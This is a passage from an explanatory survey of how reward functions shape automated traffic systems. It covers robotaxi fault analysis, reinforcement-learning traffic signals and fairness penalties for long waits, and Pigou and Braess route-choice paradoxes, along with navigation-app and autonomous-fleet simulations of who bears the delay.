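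Regulators mostly start from what a car did. In its December 2025 questions to Waymo, NHTSA defined the behaviour it was investigating as passing a bus that was preparing to load or unload passengers, was doing so, was finishing, or had its stop arm out. Such a definition covers every violation, whatever the cause. To find the cause, investigators need the car's internal records, which show what it detected, what it predicted others would do and which alternatives it rejected.

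Even those records may not reveal whether a car's perception or its objective was at fault, because an error in either can produce the same path. One way to find out is to replay the scene in simulation with the missing information corrected. If a car that missed the cones stays in its lane once the cones are added to its input, perception was at fault. If it still enters the work zone, the fault is in its predictions or its objective, and engineers can test which by correcting the predictions as well. In the school-bus case, the car would probably have stayed put with corrected predictions, so engineers would have found the wrong priority only if they had also tested what the car did when it really was in a bus's way.

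This test is easiest when the software has separate parts for perception, prediction and planning. In an end-to-end system, a single network turns camera images into a path, so there may be no list of detected cones to correct. Engineers can still edit the images or retrain the network with a different reward and compare the results, but both methods require access to the model.

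## Traffic lights that learn to reduce delay

Unlike robotaxi companies, researchers who train traffic lights usually publish their reward functions, so before a city installs a learning signal, anyone can work out who it would keep waiting. Most published rewards depend on the total delay or the total queue of vehicles, which can be low even when a few waits are very long.

### What the controller detects and decides

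In *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for a simulated crossroads with three lanes on each approach. The controller has four phases, each a set of movements that have a green light together: north–south traffic going straight or right, north–south traffic turning left, and the same two for east–west. At each decision, it can extend the current phase by one second or change to another, which first requires 3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of red in every direction. It receives the position and speed of every car within 150 metres (up to 19 cars per lane), the phase that ran last, and the time since each phase last ran, but no input that represents a pedestrian.

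Controllers that serve pedestrians need more detectors. Poudel and colleagues simulated eight signals on the campus road in Charlotte, one at a junction and seven at crossings between junctions. Their controller detects vehicles within 10 to 15 metres of each signal and pedestrians within 5 to 10 metres. Every 10 seconds it chooses one of four phases for the junction and gives either vehicles or pedestrians priority at each of the other crossings. The Melbourne controller that Zhang and colleagues trained also receives the number of people in each vehicle and the number waiting at eight places around each junction. A simulator supplies these counts exactly, but a city would have to estimate them.

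### Four common rewards

| Reward | Score at each step | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | $-\sum_l q_l$ | Cars queuing in every lane $l$ |
| Total delay | $-N_t$ | Cars near the junction that have not yet passed the lights |
| Throughput | $N_t^{\text{out}}$ | Cars that passed the lights during the step |
| Pressure | $-(x_{\text{in}} - x_{\text{out}})$ | Cars on the roads into the junction, minus cars on the roads out |

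The second reward measures delay because a car that takes 40 seconds to get through is counted 40 times, once a second. The sum is the total travel time. Since the time a car would need on an empty road is fixed, reducing the total reduces the delay. Queue length is the most common reward. Of the 44 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 12 used only queue length.

Pressure comes from a method called max-pressure control, which needs no learning. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, give the usual formula for the pressure of a phase $\phi$:

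$$P_\phi = \sum_{(l,m)\in\phi} c(l,m)\Bigl[x(l,m) - \sum_p s(m,p)\,x(m,p)\Bigr]$$

Here $x(l,m)$ is the number of cars going from road $l$ to road $m$, and $c(l,m)$ is the rate at which they can pass on green. The second sum is the average queue at the far end of road $m$, weighted by the share $s(m,p)$ of cars that turn into each road $p$. The controller gives green to the phase with the highest pressure. If 12 cars are waiting to enter a road where the average queue is 10, they count as 2, so 5 cars heading for an empty road go first. This stops the lights from sending cars into a jam.

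Max-pressure control is mathematically guaranteed to stop queues from growing without limit if any way of running the lights could do so, provided that the roads have room for queues of any length. But the guarantee covers the average total queue, not any one driver's wait. A car waiting on a side street adds only 1 to the total, even if it has been there for an hour.

Suppose a main road always has 8 cars approaching the junction, while one car arrives on a side street every 3 minutes. If the roads ahead are clear and both streams can pass at the same rate, the side street gets a green light only when a ninth car joins its queue. By then the first driver has waited 24 minutes.

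### Why one driver can wait indefinitely

A learned controller can be even worse for a side street. Suppose 20 cars are approaching on the main road and one is waiting on the side street. Letting it out would stop the 20 cars for 6 seconds each, a total delay of 120 vehicle-seconds. The controller counts delay only over the next 60 seconds, so keeping the side-street car waiting adds 60 vehicle-seconds, and the main road stays green. If another 20 cars are approaching a minute later, the comparison is the same because it leaves out the minute the driver has already waited, so the car is never let out while the main road stays this busy.

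Squaring each person's delay reverses the choice, if each car carries one person. Stopping the main road now costs 20 × 6², or 720, and leaving the side-street driver waiting costs 60², or 3,600. Squaring also makes each second of waiting cost more than the one before. For a driver who has already waited $w$ seconds, another minute adds

$$(w+60)^2 - w^2 = 120w + 3600$$

After two minutes that is 18,000, so even a much busier main road would have to stop.

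Serving the side street is fairer, but it raises the total delay from 60 to 120 vehicle-seconds, or from about 3 to 6 seconds per driver. The longest delay falls from 60 seconds to 6.

A controller that looked more than two minutes ahead would let the car out even without squaring. But a longer horizon doesn't help when the main road is saturated, meaning that cars arrive at least as fast as the lights can release them. Yan and colleagues point out that a controller rewarded for throughput should then keep the main road green all the time. A controller rewarded for reducing total delay should do the same. With their timings, serving one side-street car takes 11 seconds (two changeovers and a second of green), in which a saturated lane could have released about five cars. The junction therefore holds about four more cars until the rush hour ends than if the main road had stayed green. The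 further ahead the controller looks, the more of this added delay it counts against serving the side street.

Published average travel times may not reveal long waits, because they often leave out cars still waiting when the test ends. Yan and colleagues note that an untrained controller that never changes phase can move cars quickly on the approaches with a green light while cars on the other approaches wait extremely long. They therefore also report the share of cars that got through and, during training, how long the remaining cars had been waiting.

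### Counting people instead of vehicles

If a bus carrying 40 people waits a minute on the side street, it adds 2,400 person-seconds of delay. Stopping the main road adds only 180, with 1.5 people in each car, so the bus goes at once. *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (2026) uses a reward of this kind, which gives full buses and trams priority without any special weight because delaying them delays more people.

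A lone driver on the side street is worse off under this count. The comparison is now 60 against 180, or 60 against 420 if there is also a full bus on the main road. Even with the bus, squaring each person's delay still protects the driver, by 3,600 to 2,520.

An undetected pedestrian has no weight in any of these formulas. Stopping the main road incurs a penalty of 120, or 720 with squaring, while leaving the pedestrian at the kerb incurs none. A push button helps only once someone presses it, and it doesn't distinguish one person from a school class. If the software counts a press as one person, 25 children have the same weight as one driver.

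The definition of a delayed person matters too. The hypergraph paper counts the people in vehicles moving at less than 0.02 km/h at a given moment, and describes this as a proxy. Passengers on a bus moving at walking pace therefore don't count as delayed, and someone who has been stationary for five minutes counts no more than someone who has just stopped.

Weights chosen to reduce emissions can also favour the vehicles that pollute more. Al Asif and colleagues describe Green-Pressure, a 2025 version of max-pressure control that gives trucks and buses more weight because they pollute more when they stop and start. In simulation, it reduced both emissions and total travel time. However, its designers warned that giving better service to vehicles that pollute more could create an undesirable incentive in the long run.

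### The first equity factors

Yan and colleagues changed the throughput reward instead of squaring delays. Each car that passes the lights earns the controller $T^{\eta}$ points, where $T$ is the car's travel time through the junction in seconds and $\eta$ is the equity factor. With $\eta = 0$, every car is worth 1 point. With $\eta = 0.25$, a car that took 16 seconds is worth 2 points and one that took 256 seconds is worth 4.

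Too high a factor would backfire. A car becomes more valuable as it waits, so the controller could gain by holding it back. To prevent this, the researchers required that releasing a car now always be worth more than releasing it a second later:

$$T^{\eta} > \gamma\,(T+1)^{\eta}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In light traffic, a controller with no equity factor did better than one with $\eta = 1$, and in heavy traffic it did worse. A factor of 0.25 worked best overall. With 3,500 to 4,500 cars an hour, that controller got 93% of them through within the hour, compared with 89% for max-pressure control.

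A follow-up, *Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections via Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021), applied the idea to junctions without traffic lights. It trained a central controller that could tell automated cars on the main road to stop and let side-road traffic go. The controller earned $0.946 + 0.0027\,T$ points for each car it released, where $T$ is the car's time in seconds, so a car that took six minutes earned it about twice as many points as one that took 20 seconds.

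In simulated traffic of 1,000 to 2,000 cars an hour, 10% of them automated, the share of side-road cars that got through rose from 74% to 96%, and their median travel time fell by 61%. The automated cars on the main road took about 13 seconds longer on average, and some drivers behind them also slowed down. The people in a few automated cars therefore experienced most of the delay, while everyone on the side road benefited. This disadvantage shrank as the share of automated cars grew.

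### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies define fairness in several ways. *FairSCOSCA* (2026) lists earlier work that aimed for equal queues, similar waiting times or similar delays relative to trip length. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (2021) distinguishes fairness in how long individual vehicles are delayed from fairness in how many vehicles get through from each stream of traffic.

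The choice of penalty affects which drivers are protected. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) penalises differences in queue length between approaches to a junction. Two approaches with one car each have equal queues, even if one of the drivers has waited ten minutes. The penalty still greatly shortened the longest waits in that study, although the software controlled robot vehicles at junctions rather than traffic lights.

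All the results in the table come from simulations.

| Experiment | Compared with | Average or total waits | Longest waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poudel and colleagues, eight signals in Charlotte | Fixed timings | Cars 20.8 seconds instead of 31.3, pedestrians 2.1 instead of 5.9 | Not reported |
| *DeCoR*, exponential penalty | Longest wait multiplied by queue | Total down 55% for cars, 15% for pedestrians | Down 32% for cars, 18% for pedestrians |
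| Zhang and colleagues, three junctions in Melbourne near saturation | The learning method with the shortest pedestrian waits | Vehicles 192 seconds instead of 218, pedestrians 63 instead of 42 | Not reported |
| *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* | A method with no fairness term | No loss of efficiency | 270 to 437 seconds without the term, much shorter with it |

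The *DeCoR* result is the best evidence here that protecting those who wait longest need not reduce efficiency, because the experiment compared different forms of the reward. A linear penalty cut the longest wait for cars by 22% but barely changed the longest wait for pedestrians. The exponential penalty did better on all four measures.

Poudel and colleagues also used an exponential penalty. At each crossing between junctions, they multiplied the number of people waiting by the longest wait in seconds, divided by 10 and took the exponential. One pedestrian therefore lowers the score by about 150 points after waiting 50 seconds, and by about 22,000 after 100 seconds. The score cannot fall below −100,000. A single pedestrian's wait of about 115 seconds is enough to reach that limit, and queues at other signals then cannot lower the score further.

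The Charlotte road suits pedestrians unusually well, with about 2,200 of them an hour and only 200 vehicles. Waits were also almost the same with the learned signals as when the seven crossings had no signals and cars had to yield. At normal traffic levels, the main benefit of the learned signals over none was that people no longer had to negotiate the right of way.

Some of the improvement over fixed timings may come from shorter crossing phases. The fixed signals followed US guidance and gave pedestrians 16 seconds: a 7-second minimum plus 9 seconds to clear a 32-foot crossing at 3.5 feet per second. The learned controller could choose a new phase every 10 seconds, with 4 seconds of yellow in between, and the paper mentions no minimum crossing time. Someone who walks at 2 feet per second needs 16 seconds to get across. The reward counts people waiting to cross but has no term for those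 still crossing when their time runs out.

In Melbourne, shortening pedestrians' waits increased the average delay per traveller far more off-peak than near saturation. Near saturation, the method that cut pedestrians' waits from 63 to 42 seconds raised the average delay by only 3%. In the off-peak test described earlier, the method with the shortest pedestrian waits raised the average delay by 45%. A city could reasonably accept a 3% increase in exchange for shorter pedestrian waits but reject a 45% increase.

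Both methods were far better for pedestrians than the study's fixed timings, which gave an average off-peak wait of more than five minutes. Lights on a fixed cycle should serve every crossing in each cycle, so either this baseline was unusually weak or the figure is the total wait at several crossings on one walk.

### Minimum greens and maximum waits

Real traffic signals usually limit what the software can decide, for example by requiring minimum green times and safe changeovers. These limits protect people only once their turn comes, so they did not prevent the very long waits at the Manchester junction.

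A minimum green can even make long waits more likely, because it lengthens the stop on the main road. With 10 seconds of green for the side street and a 5-second changeover before and after, the 20 main-road cars in the example stop for 20 seconds instead of 6. Their delay totals 400 vehicle-seconds, against 60 if the side-street driver waits a minute. Squaring the waits no longer reverses the choice immediately, because the main-road cars count for 20 × 20², or 8,000, while the side-street driver's first minute counts for 3,600. The driver gets a green only after waiting about 37 seconds, when another minute would add more than 8,000.

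A maximum wait deals with the problem directly. Al Asif and colleagues describe a 2022 controller by Robbennolt and colleagues that chooses phases by pressure but must serve each one within a set number of decisions. In simulation, it reduced the excessive delays on quiet approaches and had a lower average delay than max-pressure control with a fixed order of phases. Other controllers keep the fixed order and learn only how long each phase should last. The Melbourne lights work this way, with at least 10 seconds of green per phase. According to the review, a free choice of phases is generally more efficient, so a fixed order adds some delay on average.

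These limits prevent the worst outcome, but the objective still determines how long people wait within them. A controller that is scored only on car delay and must serve a crossing within 120 seconds will tend to make pedestrians wait for most of that time whenever the road is busy. The limit also has to apply to people the detectors miss. Giving the crossing a green light in every cycle achieves this, although cars will sometimes have to stop when nobody is crossing.

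### Results on real streets

Signals that adapt to traffic without RL have existed for decades. Many cities use SCOOT, which adjusts its timings using data from road detectors, or SCATS, which chooses from a library of timing plans. Zhang and colleagues note that systems like SCATS mainly serve vehicles and often need extra features for pedestrians and cyclists, so a city can neglect pedestrians without using any learning software. *FairSCOSCA* proposes adding fairness to older adaptive signals instead of replacing them with a learning system.

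Learned signals are much rarer on real streets, partly because they often perform poorly in conditions they weren't trained on. Zou, Yang and colleagues (*Traffic-R1*, 2025) trained five earlier RL controllers on an artificial grid and tested them on traffic data from two Chinese cities. Without retraining, the controllers nearly always produced longer travel times than max-pressure control. One averaged 472 seconds per trip, compared with 274 for max-pressure control.

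Zou and colleagues' system uses reinforcement learning and has run ten junctions in an unnamed Chinese city, serving more than 55,000 drivers a day. It is a small language model trained first to match the decisions of human traffic experts, then in a simulator that scored it on queues and waiting time. In a six-week comparison with manual control, the average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3 (9%) and the maximum queue from 50.3 to 48.1 (4%). Staff also spent about 75% less time running the signals. These measurements do not cover individual waits or pedestrians.

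A system in San Anselmo, California, relies on real-time simulation, and its published description does not mention RL. Since August 2025 it has tracked cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians at the busiest junction in Marin County. It simulates the traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best timing, but only from a set of permitted plans. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), the system reduced time spent in traffic at the junction by about 30% and saved drivers a combined 91 hours over an unspecified period. The department gives no figure for pedestrians.

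Al Asif and colleagues also report field trials of methods that use neither RL nor a learned policy. In 2020, Mercader and colleagues tested a version of max-pressure control based on travel times, and it cut travel time by 4% compared with well-tuned fixed timings. Dixit and colleagues used crowdsourced data on traffic delays to set the lights at seven junctions in India and Indonesia, and delays generally fell. Crowdsourcing saves a city the cost of road detectors, but data on vehicle delays do not show how long pedestrians have been waiting to cross.

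None of these results shows whether pedestrians gained or lost. Drivers could save 30% because the lights waste less green time on empty roads, which harms nobody, or because pedestrians get fewer turns to cross. Comparing the average and longest waits at each crossing before and after the change would show which happened. The drivers' gains may also shrink if a faster junction attracts cars from other routes.

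## Route choice: one driver's fastest route and everyone's travel time

A navigation service usually looks for the fastest route for the driver who asks. It can do this well for every driver and still slow traffic down, because a driver's own travel time doesn't include the delay their car causes others. Such an effect on other people is called an externality. The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920, using an example with two roads.

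### Pigou's two roads

Suppose 1,000 drivers are driving from one town to another. A wide road always takes 1 minute. A narrow road takes $x/1000$ minutes when $x$ drivers use it, so it takes half a minute with 500 drivers and a full minute only with all 1,000. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everyone takes it, and together the drivers spend 1,000 minutes travelling.

This is a user equilibrium, a traffic pattern in which no driver can arrive sooner by changing route alone. The system optimum is the pattern with the lowest total travel time for everyone. With $x$ drivers on the narrow road, the total in minutes is

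$$T(x) = x\cdot\frac{x}{1000} + (1000 - x)$$

The total travel time is lowest when $x$ is 500. The drivers on the narrow road then spend 250 minutes in total and those on the wide road spend 500, which makes 750 minutes.

A charge can move drivers from the first pattern to the second. A driver who joins $x$ others on the narrow road adds a thousandth of a minute to each of their trips, or $x/1000$ minutes altogether. If the government charges each driver on the narrow road a sum worth that much time, the trip and the charge together are equivalent to $2x/1000$ minutes. Drivers stop choosing the narrow road once 500 are on it, because that total then equals the minute they would spend on the wide road.

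With the charge, traffic reaches the optimum, and half the drivers travel for 60 seconds and the other half for 30. Neither half is better off, because the slower half save no time and the faster half pay the equivalent of the 30 seconds they save. The whole gain of 250 minutes goes to whoever collects the charge. Returning the money equally to all 1,000 drivers would leave each better off by the equivalent of 15 seconds.

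A fixed charge affects poorer drivers more. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) note in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* that reviews of road pricing find that its benefits exceed its costs, but mainly because people drive less. It is less clear that charges spread the remaining traffic over better routes.

Economists call the ratio between the two totals the price of anarchy. Here it is 1,000/750, or 4/3. The ratio can't be higher than this on any network where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic and each driver is a tiny part of the flow. Real roads slow down more abruptly as they fill. If the narrow road took $(x/1000)^4$ minutes, everyone would still choose it and spend 1,000 minutes in total, but the lowest possible total would be 465.

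In Pigou's example, good advice can also stop helping as more people receive it. Suppose drivers know only about the wide road until an app tells them about the narrow one.

| App users | Total travel time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 minutes |
| 250 | 812.5 minutes |
| 500 | 750 minutes |
| 750 | 812.5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,000 minutes |

The app gives each user the fastest available route, no matter how many drivers use the app. The first 500 users reduce total travel time by 250 minutes, but the next 500 increase it by the same amount.

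### Braess's paradox

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road can slow everyone down. Suppose 4,000 drivers can choose between two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes $T/100$ minutes with $T$ cars on it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow stretch comes first on one route and last on the other. Drivers split evenly, so every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

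Then a very short link road opens between the midpoints of the two routes, so drivers can use both narrow stretches and avoid both wide ones. The first driver to try this needs about 40 minutes. Others follow until all 4,000 do the same, and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody gains by returning to an old route, because a full narrow stretch and a wide one together take 85 minutes.

In some cities, traffic has sped up after a road was removed, as it did around central Seoul after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway. Braess's paradox is one possible explanation, but some people also stop driving when a road closes, which would speed up traffic too.

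### Short cuts through residential streets

A navigation app can have the same effect as a new link road by showing thousands of drivers a street that only locals used before. The jams in Los Gatos probably arose this way. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design* (2017) models the process for a freeway. As more drivers use apps, more of them leave the freeway for shortcuts. This sometimes relieves the freeway, but it moves cars onto roads with traffic lights and stop signs, which handle traffic less efficiently.

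Drivers' travel times don't include the harm to people who live along the short cut. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists noise, pollution, danger outside schools, jams that block access to hospitals, and road wear that local authorities and residents have to pay to repair. It relies on press coverage, including a 2017 *New York Times* article about quiet neighbourhoods.

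Reports like these show that residents noticed a problem, but not how much of the traffic came from apps. Drivers who know the area take side streets when the main road is jammed, even without an app. To separate the two causes, a city would need traffic counts from the same streets before and after apps became common, or from days when a service changed its recommendations.

### Navigation services in three Italian cities

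Simulations can vary the number of app users while keeping everything else the same. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) did this for the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. The researchers took trips from the GPS data of private cars and requested routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. In each simulation, some cars followed one service's advice, and the others took roughly the fastest route, with random deviations to imitate human error. The researchers raised the share of users from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and ran the simulation ten times at each level.

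| City | Number of different road segments in use, at full adoption | CO₂ per car in heavy traffic | Main roads' share of emissions, from no adoption to full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12% to 14% lower | Lowest at 70% to 80% adoption | 18% to 36% |
| Milan | 4% to 7% lower | 19% to 22% lower at full adoption with Google Maps and TomTom | 10% to 26% |
| Rome | 10% to 14% lower | 0.5% to 9% higher at full adoption with four of the six services | 26% to 34% |

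In heavy traffic, a small share of app users reduced emissions in all three cities. As adoption grew, the effect depended on which roads the services favoured. They sent cars to main roads with spare capacity in Florence and Milan, but to main roads that were already busy in Rome, which may explain why emissions rose there. The best level of adoption in Rome was between 20% and 70%, depending on the service.

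One version of TomTom weighs fuel consumption as well as time, but emissions from the cars it routed followed much the same pattern as with the others. Choosing a low-fuel route for each car separately can still put too many cars on the same route.

The apps can bring benefits. Besides the large reductions in Milan, Cornacchia and colleagues cite a Google Maps simulation in Salt Lake City in which the app's routing cut average travel time by 6.5% and CO₂ emissions by 1.7%. But the size of such gains depends on how badly the simulated drivers choose routes without an app. If real drivers know their city better than the simulated ones do, the apps help less.

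Apps may still cause the short cuts people complain about, despite the shift to main roads in this experiment. The researchers asked each service for routes based on typical traffic and deliberately left out live information on accidents and roadworks. This excluded unexpected blockages on main roads, which are when an app is most likely to send drivers through side streets. Other studies that the paper reviews found that apps moved traffic from highways to local streets and parks, or exposed more people to nitrogen oxides.

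Both patterns could occur in the same city. People beside main roads would then get more traffic on ordinary days, and people on side streets would get more when something goes wrong. Emissions per road do not show who lives there, so a city that wanted to know whether poorer residents bear more of the pollution would have to combine the traffic figures with census data. Counting complaints would be a poor substitute, because people notice a sudden increase in traffic on a quiet street more easily than a gradual increase on a busy one.

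### When everyone reacts to the same jam

Live information can cause a different problem if many drivers react to it at once. Suppose 1,000 cars set off every ten minutes and can take either of two motorways. Each motorway takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars that chose it. If 600 cars take the first and 400 take the second, the trips last 16 and 14 minutes. An app then sends the next 1,000 cars to the second motorway, which now takes 20 minutes while the first is empty. It sends the following 1,000 to the first. If this pattern continues, every trip takes 20 minutes, compared with 15 if the cars split evenly.

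Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, proved that widespread use of routing apps can produce such swings in a mathematical model of traffic. To counter this, they propose limiting how fast drivers react. In the example, if the app moved only a tenth of the slower motorway's traffic at a time, the split would stay within about 40 cars of even and the average trip would take about 15 minutes. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) describes another failure, in which some traffic cannot enter the network and queues at the entrance.

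### Cars that learn their own routes

AVs could also use reinforcement learning to learn routes from their own trips. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, with 22 simulated commuters choosing between two routes. Cars on the shorter route must give way to cars from the longer one where the two meet.

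If everyone takes the short route, nobody has to give way and the average trip takes 53.1 seconds, compared with 65.9 seconds if everyone takes the long route. Both patterns are user equilibria. A driver who switched from the long route to the short one alone would have to wait for the others to pass, so nobody has a reason to switch, although everyone would be better off if they all switched together.

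The researchers let the human drivers settle on the short route for 200 days and then replaced one of them with a learning AV. It soon found the best route with each of the three algorithms they tried. They then replaced ten drivers with AVs. Each AV was rewarded only for its own short travel time, except under the algorithms designed for cooperation, which used a shared reward. Only two of the seven algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, found the best route within 8,000 simulated days (about 22 years of daily commuting), and they needed roughly 6,000 days. Some of the others had trouble with as few as four AVs.

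Learning is harder with ten AVs because each one changes what the others experience. At first they try both routes at random, so about half of them take the long route on any given day. Cars on the short route give way to those on the long route, which makes the short route look slow while the AVs are learning about it. As each AV changes how it chooses routes, the others' past experience also becomes less useful.

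The next table gives the average for all 22 vehicles after training. This average is more informative than separate averages for AVs and humans, because the drivers that AVs replaced already had longer trips than the rest. In the last column, the remaining human drivers also adapt by switching routes with a probability of 10%.

| AV algorithm | Average trip, humans keep to the short route | Average trip, humans adapt |
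|---|---|---|
| No AVs | 53.1 seconds | Not applicable |
| MAPPO | 54.0 seconds | 72.3 seconds |
| IPPO | 57.4 seconds | 70.1 seconds |
| The other five | 67.0 to 71.8 seconds | 65.6 to 72.2 seconds |

When humans adapted, the two successful algorithms still stabilised, but most cars ended up on the long route. Some algorithms that never stabilised gave shorter average trips, so stable behaviour alone doesn't show that a system has learned well.

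Psarou and colleagues describe the network as a deliberately simple case. Commuters leave at the same time every day and choose between two routes, while a real network can offer up to 10⁴⁰. The researchers expect the problem to be worse in a city. That is plausible, but this network is also unusually sensitive to a wrong choice, since one car on the wrong route can hold up everyone on the right one. A fleet operator that knew the network could also send all ten cars down the short route without any learning.

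The 22 years would matter only if the AVs learned on real streets. A company would normally train them in simulation first, but the researchers argue that no simulator yet predicts human route choice well enough, so some learning would have to continue in traffic. Controlling all the AVs centrally sped up learning a little in some cases, but required sharing passengers' origins and destinations.

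*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), by the same research group, tested larger networks with up to 1,035 drivers. It replaced 40% of drivers with AVs in simulations of St. Arnoult and Provins in France and Ingolstadt in Germany. Only one of four learning algorithms produced faster trips than human route choice, and only in St. Arnoult, the smallest town. In all three towns, the AVs did better with a rule that ignores traffic and always takes the route that would be fastest on empty roads.

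The human drivers in Ingolstadt lost the most time while the AVs were learning. Their trips had taken about 4.2 minutes and became 0.7 to 1.2 minutes longer on average, depending on the algorithm. If a fleet learned this way on real streets, other drivers' trips would take longer during its training.

### Six objectives for the same fleet

Engineers who write a fleet's reward can make it count other people's travel time. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, tested six objectives in a simulation of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. Its 1,200 drivers travelled from two origins to two destinations, with three routes for each pair. The drivers first learned their routes for 1,000 days. The researchers then replaced 377 of them with AVs, which trained for 3,000 days while the remaining human drivers kept to what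 they had learned. In the last 2,000 days, both groups adapted to each other.

Each AV tried to minimise

$$r = \varphi_1 T_{\text{own}} + \varphi_2 T_{\text{group}} + \varphi_3 T_{\text{other}} + \varphi_4 T_{\text{all}}$$

where $T_{\text{own}}$ is its own travel time and the other three are average travel times for AVs, for human drivers and for everyone. The averages cover only traffic within five minutes of the AV's departure. A negative weight rewards the AV for making that group slower. The table gives the weights in the order of the formula and the change in travel time compared with the period before AVs, so a minus sign means faster trips.

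| Objective | Weights | AVs | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −4.57% | +0.70% | −0.96% |
| Collaborative | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | −4.28% | +0.71% | −0.86% |
| Competitive | 2, 0, −1, 0 | −4.59% | +0.75% | −0.93% |
| Social | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | −4.21% | +0.66% | −0.87% |
| Altruistic | 0, 0, 0, 1 | +23.06% | −0.27% | +7.06% |
| Malicious | 0, 0, −1, 0 | +36.29% | +5.43% | +15.12% |

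Every AV that gave weight to its own travel time made its trip faster than the driver it had replaced, while the remaining human drivers became slightly slower. Under the selfish objective, about a third of the time AVs saved was time that human drivers lost, and the rest came from traffic using the roads more efficiently. The AVs gained mainly by filling the best routes, which pushed some humans onto worse ones. The effect on humans varied a lot with their destination.

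Altruistic AVs, whose objective was to minimise everyone's average travel time, raised it by 7%. Akman and colleagues take this as a sign that the objective is hard to learn. A likely reason is that the average depends mostly on what other cars do, so an AV's score doesn't show whether its own choice of route helped. This would also explain why the social AVs behaved almost exactly like the selfish ones. Half their score was an average they could hardly influence, so their routes depended on the other half, their own travel time.

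### Rewarding cars for causing less delay

Pigou's charge avoids this problem because it depends only on the delay that one driver causes. In October 2025, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a reward on the same principle. After each simulated day, they ran the day again without one of the AVs and kept everyone else's route the same. The differences in the others' travel times are the AV's marginal cost. With the signs set so that a higher score is better, AV $j$ receives

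$$r_j = -e_j - \beta\sum_{i\neq j}\tanh\bigl(e_i - e_i^{-j}\bigr)$$

Here $e_i$ is driver $i$'s travel time in seconds, $e_i^{-j}$ is the same driver's travel time in the run without AV $j$, and $\beta$ sets how much weight the AV's objective gives to others.

The function tanh squeezes each difference into the range from −1 to 1, which stops extreme values from disrupting the learning. But a delay of 3 seconds then counts as 0.995 and a delay of ten minutes as 1, so the sum is close to the number of drivers the AV slows down minus the number it speeds up. Pigou's charge, by contrast, rises with the length of the delay.

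On the network with two routes and ten AVs, the new reward shortened trips for both AVs and human drivers. After a few hundred days of training, selfish AVs averaged 62 to 66 seconds and human drivers 64 to 70. With the new reward, AVs averaged 57 to 59 seconds and humans 51 to 52, close to the best possible result. Some AVs came near the best route after only 100 days. Results were similar whether the reward counted delays to everyone or only to other AVs.

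On this network, though, the fastest route for each driver is also the best for everyone. The reward helped the AVs find it sooner, but they didn't have to accept slower trips. The researchers also tried ten AVs among 111 drivers in St. Arnoult, where the two goals conflict. Everyone's total travel time fell by 5 seconds, from 27,494 to 27,489, which is less than the variation between runs. Travel times fell for six of the ten AVs and rose for four.

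Psarou, Rams and colleagues tested the idea with more AVs and a longer training period in a follow-up paper, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026). They dropped the tanh function so that the reward counted the full length of every delay, and trained AVs for 10,000 simulated days in Ingolstadt and Provins. The table shows how travel times in Ingolstadt changed when AVs replaced 40% of drivers.

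| AV objective | Human drivers | AVs | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own travel time only | +1.7% | −3.7% | −0.5% |
| Others' delay at a weight of 0.1 | +1.1% | −3.8% | −0.9% |
| Others' delay at a weight of 0.2 | About +1.0% | About −2.5% | About −0.4% |

The lower weight removed about a third of the harm to human drivers without slowing the AVs, but human drivers were still worse off than before the AVs arrived.

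Doubling the weight to 0.2 cancelled the overall benefit, which is odd because 0.2 should still be too low. At a weight of 1, an AV's own time plus the delay it causes equals its whole effect on everyone's total travel time, so a fleet that learned perfectly would have every reason to reduce that total. The problem is probably in the learning. Removing one car from a simulation slightly changes the timing of many others, and adding up those changes over 1,034 drivers could produce a noisy score.

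The method also requires a lot of computation, because each AV needs an extra simulation for every day of training. In Ingolstadt, this came to over 4 million simulations. Giving the social reward only to the 40% of AVs whose choices affected traffic most kept about two-thirds of the benefit for human drivers and cut the number of extra simulations by about 40%.

### What an operator would gain

A company is more likely to adopt a social reward if its own passengers arrive sooner. In Ingolstadt, the average AV's travel time was about the same with the selfish reward and the milder social one, and the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. The social reward did not noticeably slow the fleet, but it gave the company no clear reason to switch.

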